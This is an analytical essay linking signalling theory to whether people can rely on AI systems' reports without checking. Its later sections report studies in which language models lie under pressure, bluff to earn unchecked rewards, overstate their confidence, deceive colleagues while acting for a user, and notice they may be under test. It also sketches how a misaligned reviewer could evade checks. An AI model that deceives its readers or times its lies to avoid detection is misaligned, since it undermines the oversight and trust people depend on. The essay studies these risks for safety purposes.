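The 2023 model by Számadó and colleagues states the case against it in general form. Let z be the amount of some resource that the sender obtains, B(z) its benefit, and ẑ the amount that the receiver would want to give if it knew the sender's quality q. For honesty to be stable, a further term T, added to B, must make ẑ the best amount for the sender as well. Near ẑ, that term has the form

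T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The part with B′ cancels the sender's incentive to ask for slightly more. The squared part, with ε above zero, makes any small departure from ẑ a loss for the sender. D(q) is an honest sender's cost (if negative) or gain (if positive) from signalling. The conditions for honesty do not limit D(q), so an honest signal can be costly, free or even rewarding in itself. When benefits and costs multiply instead of adding, the three parts are no longer independent, but free and rewarding honest signals remain possible. The model describes only equilibria and does not show that a population would reach an honest one.

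This is difficult to test in nature because honest animals never incur the cost of a dishonest signal. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, a study of young birds, points out that well-fed chicks do not beg voluntarily, so researchers would have to make them beg to measure the cost.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, ran an experiment with 196 students in Budapest over 12 sessions. In each round, a sender of high or low quality chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who could not see the sender's quality decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders of either quality earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned the same amount if they gave it to a high-quality sender or refused a low-quality one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and participants switched roles between rounds.

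The researchers varied two things, giving nine versions of the game. One was how much more the "strong" symbol cost than the "weak" one, and whether that difference depended on the sender's quality. The other was whether a high-quality sender paid 100 forints for the strong symbol, got it free or received 100 for using it. Each row of the table averages over the other factor:

| Version | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
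|---|---|---|
| Both symbols cost the same | 49% | 48% |
| Strong symbol costs every sender 1,500 more | 56% | 52% |
| Strong symbol costs low-quality senders 1,500 more, high-quality senders 200 more | 71% | 58% |
| High-quality sender receives 100 for strong symbol | 59% | 55% |
| High-quality sender gets strong symbol free | 57% | 53% |
| High-quality sender pays 100 for strong symbol | 60% | 52% |

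Honesty rose when faking was expensive for low-quality senders in particular. The price that high-quality senders paid made no significant difference. (When both symbols cost the same, "strong" was an arbitrary label. Groups did develop their own conventions, but receivers still did no better than chance.)

The experiment only partly supports the trade-off view. Even with the best incentives, receivers were right just 58 percent of the time, and no version reached full honesty. In the third row, a high-quality sender who chose the strong symbol always gave up the 200 forints that the weak one would have paid, even when the strong symbol was nominally free. The results therefore suggest that relative costs matter more than absolute ones, but the experiment did not test honesty that requires no sacrifice.

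### When small lies are cheap

For honesty to be free, the penalty must rise steeply as soon as a claim exceeds the truth, but many penalties rise slowly at first. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty of this kind to Crawford and Sobel's game. A sender that claims m when the state is θ loses k(m − θ)², where k now measures the severity of the penalty instead of relatedness. The penalty might come from random audits, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

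Under this rule, the penalty for a tiny lie is almost zero and smaller than the gain, so complete truthfulness is not an equilibrium, however large k is. Claims rise until the added penalty for exaggerating further equals the added gain, which happens about b/k above the truth over most of the scale.

In the department head example, with a bias of 0.12 and k equal to 1, a head who needs 0.40 of the fund asks for about 0.52. The manager knows how much heads exaggerate and grants 0.40. An honest request for 0.40 would get only 0.28, because the manager would discount that too. If talk were free, the head could answer every discount with a bigger exaggeration, but here each increase hurts the head more than the last, so the escalation stops.

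Heads reveal their exact need except near the top of the scale, where they run out of larger claims. Those who need more than about 0.83 all ask for the whole fund and get 0.92. The manager's expected loss falls from 0.0352 with free talk to about 0.0004. The head's expected loss also falls, from 0.0496 to about 0.027 including the penalty for lying, so a sender can gain from a penalty on its own lies.

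Lying costs also let some information through when the bias, b, is too large for free talk to convey any. Free talk works only when b is below ¼, but Kartik shows that with lying costs of intensity k, b only has to be below k + ¼. As k grows, claims approach the truth.

The inflated requests resemble the reports of the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested. This doesn't show that lying is costly for those models, because the experiment rewarded them for being easy to decode.

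### Common interests or differential costs

Zack M. Davis's blog post *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs* states its thesis in its title. Davis imagines a gazelle and a cheetah connected by a telegraph wire. Every gazelle would claim to be too fast to catch, so no cheetah would bother to learn the code. But a gazelle that leaps high with stiff legs can convince the cheetah, because a weak or injured one could not leap as high.

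Davis's post cites Lachmann and colleagues' paper and accepts that only departures from the convention need to be costly, and that this works best for claims that others can verify. The thesis therefore fits the sparrow's badge, random checks and Kartik's lying costs. The paper's result would contradict the thesis if "signal costs" meant costs to honest senders, but Davis does not use the term that way.

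The wording is still too narrow. Begging in the Sidney game can be fully honest under conflict even though it costs every chick the same, because some chicks benefit more than others. "Differential trade-offs" would cover that case. "Common interests" also has to include partly shared interests, since Crawford and Sobel's biased senders still convey some information for free.

Even with those changes, the thesis has exceptions, such as Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's game with reversed rankings. But evolution did not settle at such equilibria in their simulations, so the amended thesis is still a good guide to where lasting communication is likely.

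## Whether an AI system's reports can be trusted without checking

The result about common interest suggests an argument for acting on an AI system's reports without checking them. An aligned system and its reader agree on the best action in every state, so the system gains nothing by misleading the reader. Its reports are therefore honest even though they are costless.

Trusting an AI system's reports without checking requires more than alignment. The system must also be accurate, since an honest sender can be mistaken, and the system and its reader must have reached the honest equilibrium rather than a babbling one, in which messages carry no information. Above all, the reader must know that the system shares their interests. Revere knows that the sexton is on his side, but someone reading an AI system's report usually doesn't know whether the system is on theirs. The system can't settle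 this by saying that it is aligned, because a misaligned system would say the same.

### What a check is worth

How much this doubt matters depends on the stakes. Suppose an AI system reviews plans, 90 percent of which are safe. It always reports the truth if it is aligned and always reports "safe" if it is misaligned. The reader is 95 percent confident that it is aligned.

A plan then has a 90.5 percent chance of being reported safe: 85.5 percent from an aligned system that sees a safe plan, and 5 percent from a misaligned system. The chance that a plan is unsafe but reported safe is 0.5 percent, so about 0.55 percent of plans reported safe are unsafe (0.005/0.905).

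Suppose also that a check costs 1 and always reveals the truth. The table shows how much harm it prevents on average:

| Confidence in alignment | Chance that a plan reported safe is unsafe | Value of a check if the harm is 100 | Value of a check if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.55% | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 99.5% | 0.056% | 0.056 | 0.56 |

At 95 percent confidence, the check is not worth making against a harm of 100 but is well worth making against a harm of 1,000. At 99.5 percent, it is not worth making even against a harm of 1,000. Evidence of alignment can therefore replace checks on individual reports by raising confidence.

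Confidence that a system is aligned can't make up for inaccuracy in its reports. If an aligned system overlooks one unsafe plan in twenty, then even at 99.5 percent confidence that the system is aligned, about 0.6 percent of the plans it reports as safe are unsafe, and checking is again worthwhile when the potential harm is 1,000.

The calculation also changes when one system writes many reports, because a check on one of them is evidence about the rest. A misaligned system that always reported "safe" would soon look suspicious even without checks, since ten such reports in a row should lower the reader's confidence in the system from 95 to 87 percent. But it could avoid this by calling a random tenth of plans unsafe, to match the known rate. If each unsafe plan causes a harm of 100, a reader who accepts 1,000 "safe" reports unchecked faces a 5 percent chance of losing about 10,000, or an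 expected loss of 500. Checking the first 44 would cost 44 and expose such a system with 99 percent probability, even though a single check on its own would cost more than the loss it could be expected to prevent.

### Advisers with unknown motives

Checking only the first 44 reports won't catch a system that tells the truth 44 times and then starts to lie. Sobel (1985) modeled this problem in *A Theory of Credibility*. An adviser whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by providing accurate information, so even a hostile one has a reason to tell the truth until it can gain enough by lying. Suppose that being believed in the future is worth 50 to a hostile adviser, and that one exposed lie would end that trust. The adviser will tell the truth whenever a lie would gain it less than 50. Its advice is useful in those cases, but a perfect record on small matters is weak evidence of what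 it will do on a large one.

One remedy is to test a system in situations it can't tell from real ones. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a model by Chen and colleagues in which a misaligned system that cannot remember earlier tests either eventually misbehaves or behaves well throughout to avoid detection. It is doubtful that this would work on current models, because the AI agents in the simulated workplace of *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) often mentioned that they might be being tested.

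Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that doubts about motives can also lead a well-meaning adviser to lie. Morris imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker may think she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, purely to keep her influence over later decisions.

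In the formal model, an adviser sees an imperfect signal of whether the state is 0 or 1. A good adviser has the same preferences as the decision maker, while a bad one always wants a higher action. In the final round, when reputation no longer matters, a good adviser reports truthfully and a bad one always says 1. If the adviser is good with probability 0.8 and the signal is right 90 percent of the time, hearing 1 raises the decision maker's estimated probability that the state is 1 from 0.5 to 0.77. If the adviser were known to be good, it would rise to 0.9.

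A good adviser therefore wants a better reputation before that round. Bad advisers say 1 more often, so saying 1 damages an adviser's reputation even when it proves correct, and saying 0 improves it. A good adviser may then say 0 after seeing 1. If she cares enough about later decisions, only babbling equilibria remain, in which the decision maker learns nothing from either kind of adviser. Reputation also restrains bad advisers and helps the decision maker identify them, and Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm.

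In the plan-review example, "safe" is the message that raises suspicion, so an aligned system that wanted readers to heed its later reports might call a safe plan unsafe. It would have no reason to do this if it considered only the current plan. But if a system cares about its future influence, sharing the reader's interests may not be enough to make it honest unless the reader knows they share them.

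### Limiting what a false report can do

A reader who can't determine an AI system's motives can still limit how much its report can affect their decisions. Fudenberg and Liang consider a decision maker who must choose which patients to treat and knows that 40 percent of them need treatment. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. The decision maker gives an AI system another fact about each patient, which splits the patients into two groups containing 40 and 60 percent of them, and asks how that fact relates to the need for treatment. The system's answer must be consistent with what the decision maker already knows.

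In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, and the system reports this correctly. The decision maker gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the groups are the same as in the best case, but the system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report passes the check against known facts. The decision maker treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

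The decision maker can hedge by choosing a fact that singles out slightly less than a fifth of the patients. The system can then no longer make a case for treating the larger group, because fewer than half of its members could need treatment. This limits the share of patients who get the wrong treatment to a fifth, but the same limit applies to those who get the right one.

| How far to rely on the AI system | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when the weight on the worst case is |
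|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0.4 | −0.6 | below ⅓ |
| Hedge | 0.2 | −0.2 | between ⅓ and ½ |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | above ½ |

If the weight on the worst case is the probability that the system is misaligned, a reader who is 95 percent confident that it is aligned should rely fully on its reports. This assumes that a wrong treatment does only as much harm as a right one does good. If it did nine times as much harm, the same reasoning would support full reliance only when the probability of misalignment was below 10 percent.

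### Where a bias could come from

An AI system can be misaligned without being hostile. Developers who train a model on people's ratings of its answers may teach it sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A company that offers the model to the public may also want users to rely on it more than is good for them.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, identify both sources of bias and model their effect on an AI agent's stated confidence. A user can do a task herself or pay the agent a smaller fee to try. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. A strategic agent wants only the fees, which it collects even if it fails. Consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because if the user believed the agent was always honest, she would attribute any failure to bad luck, and the agent could exaggerate without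 hurting its reputation.

The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this behavior would destroy 68 percent of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71 percent comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood the agent's incentives could not recover it.

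Automated rewards can have a similar effect. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether short programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which the grader did not check, for a smaller but certain reward. At the start of training, one model's counterexamples worked 73.5 percent of the time. If a working counterexample earns a reward of 1, the honest answer on a buggy program earns more on average only if "correct" earns less than 0.735.

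This comparison predicted the results fairly well. The researchers tested it in seven settings, including logic puzzles and math problems on which "I don't know" earned the unchecked reward. When the honest answer earned more reward at the start, every run ended with the model giving it in more than 20 percent of the relevant cases. When it earned less, honesty usually collapsed, although some models avoided this by getting better at the honest task in time. After one such collapse, the researchers could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity, so the model could still tell what was right but had learned to bluff. Setting the reward for "buggy" too high also caused errors. At three times the break-even reward, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

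Bias can also come from loyalty to someone other than the reader. In an experiment by Taraz and colleagues, AI agents represented four employees in assigning work. Private messages showed that two of the employees wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them and to keep the reason secret. Other agents pressed these two employees' agents to explain their choices. Of 140 agents built on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those made false claims or presented some other true consideration as their real reason. Nobody had told them to deceive, and they could have declined to explain or given way. Such an agent may be aligned with its user, but it does not have a common interest with the colleagues who read its messages.

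### Telling lies from mistakes

To measure lying, researchers need to know what a model believes as well as what is true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model about the same fact in two ways. One prompt gives it a reason to lie, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organization with something to hide. Other prompts ask neutrally, several times, to see whether its answers are consistent. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, the researchers count that as a lie, whether or not the belief is correct.

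The researchers tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases. In the listed results, lie rates ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

Many later models do much better. Scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard range from about 42 to about 96 percent. But the score is the share of cases without a lie, which includes evasive answers and cases in which the model has no stable belief. These make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses, so a model that scores 96 may have stated its belief truthfully in only 61 to 71 percent of cases. The forum post *smarter models lie less* criticizes this scoring and adds that a sufficiently capable model could recognize a test and pretend to be honest.

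Even telling a lie from a mistake can be hard in practice. *Did you lie?* (2026) examines a dataset that labels an answer a lie if the model gets the question right when it is phrased harmlessly but wrong when it is phrased to suggest harm. A second model disputed the official answer in 34 percent of the samples labeled as lies, compared with 13 percent of those labeled as honest, so some of the supposed lies may not be lies.

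### What honesty training changes

Training can reduce lying on these tests. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a method that halved how often two models lied under pressure from an assigned persona, on MASK questions not used in training. The method had less effect on requests to write disinformation.

A more targeted approach is to train a model to report honestly on its own conduct, however well it did the task. OpenAI's work on "confessions" does this by rewarding the honesty of a self-report separately from success at the task. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used examples instead of rewards. They trained GPT-4.1 on just 770 short dialogues in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right.

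The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with an aim it was told to keep secret, such as getting a user's email address while posing as a tutor. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret aim when asked. Afterward, it nearly always admitted having one and almost never confessed to an aim it did not have. On a scale that penalizes both missed secrets and false confessions, the score rose from 0 to 0.98. But the model pursued its secret aims as successfully as before.

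That last result bears on whether honesty training creates a common interest or a cost of lying. If the training had made the model share the user's interests, the model should have stopped pursuing the secret aims. It acted more like the sender in Kartik's model, who has a conflict of interest with the receiver and an aversion to lying. But its aversion applied to direct questions and did not stop it from deceiving users during the task. The researchers supplied each aim in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a model would act the same way with an aim it had acquired in training.

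In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, lying had a cost during training only when the honest answer earned more reward on average than a bluff. That cost ends when training ends, leaving whatever habit the model has learned. The habit could be a preference for readers to be accurately informed, which would be a common interest at least as far as reports are concerned. It could also be an aversion to lying, or a tendency to say whatever a grader would accept. This last tendency is neither a common interest nor a cost of lying, and it doesn't keep reports accurate when graders are wrong.

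Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that an outside observer can't always tell these possibilities apart. In their example, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather and grade its answers on temperature, rain and wind, which they can measure. They then ask whether the sun was shining, which they can't measure. An honest system reports its best guess, while another reports what the graders would judge to be true. If every grade during training is correct, both systems get perfect scores. Therefore, no training method that relies on feedback and looks only at behavior can guarantee an honest system. The theorem does not show that the dishonest outcome is likely, and it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

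### Trusting motives or checking statements

One response is to judge what AI systems say rather than their motives. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed this before chatbots were in wide use. It called for AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its time should have recognized as too likely to be false. Some institutions would certify systems, and others would rule on disputed statements. The test would be whether a statement is true, not whether the system believes it. This avoids having to determine what a system believes, and it gives the system no incentive to come to believe convenient falsehoods.

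In signaling theory's terms, such a standard creates a deviation cost if violations have consequences, so it can work even when nobody knows whether the system is aligned. Its proposers worried most about political capture, in which whoever controls the judges uses them for censorship or propaganda, so they wanted the rules to target only egregious untruths. A standard for single statements would also miss some deception, because some of the agents that Taraz et al. studied misled their colleagues using only true statements.

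The case for relying on alignment is strongest where checking is hardest. Evans and colleagues themselves compare people judging a very advanced system's claims to a hunter-gatherer told that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Checking also takes time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI systems' output is growing much faster than people's ability to verify it. If someone could establish once that a system was aligned and accurate, people could rely on thousands of its reports that nobody has time to check.

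Catalini and colleagues doubt that checking an AI system once would be enough, because in their model alignment decays unless people keep working to maintain it. They also warn against leaving the checks to other AI systems, which may miss the same problems.

Individual readers may also check less than they should. In the plan-review example at 95 percent confidence, suppose an unsafe plan does harm of 1,000, of which only 100 falls on the reader. The check costs 1 and would prevent harm of 5.5 on average, but only 0.55 of that harm would have fallen on the reader, so the reader skips it. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to deploy unverified systems for this kind of reason. Hila (2026) likewise argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that skipping checks can suit each user and still lower the standard of knowledge they all share, and that institutional rules could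 counteract this.
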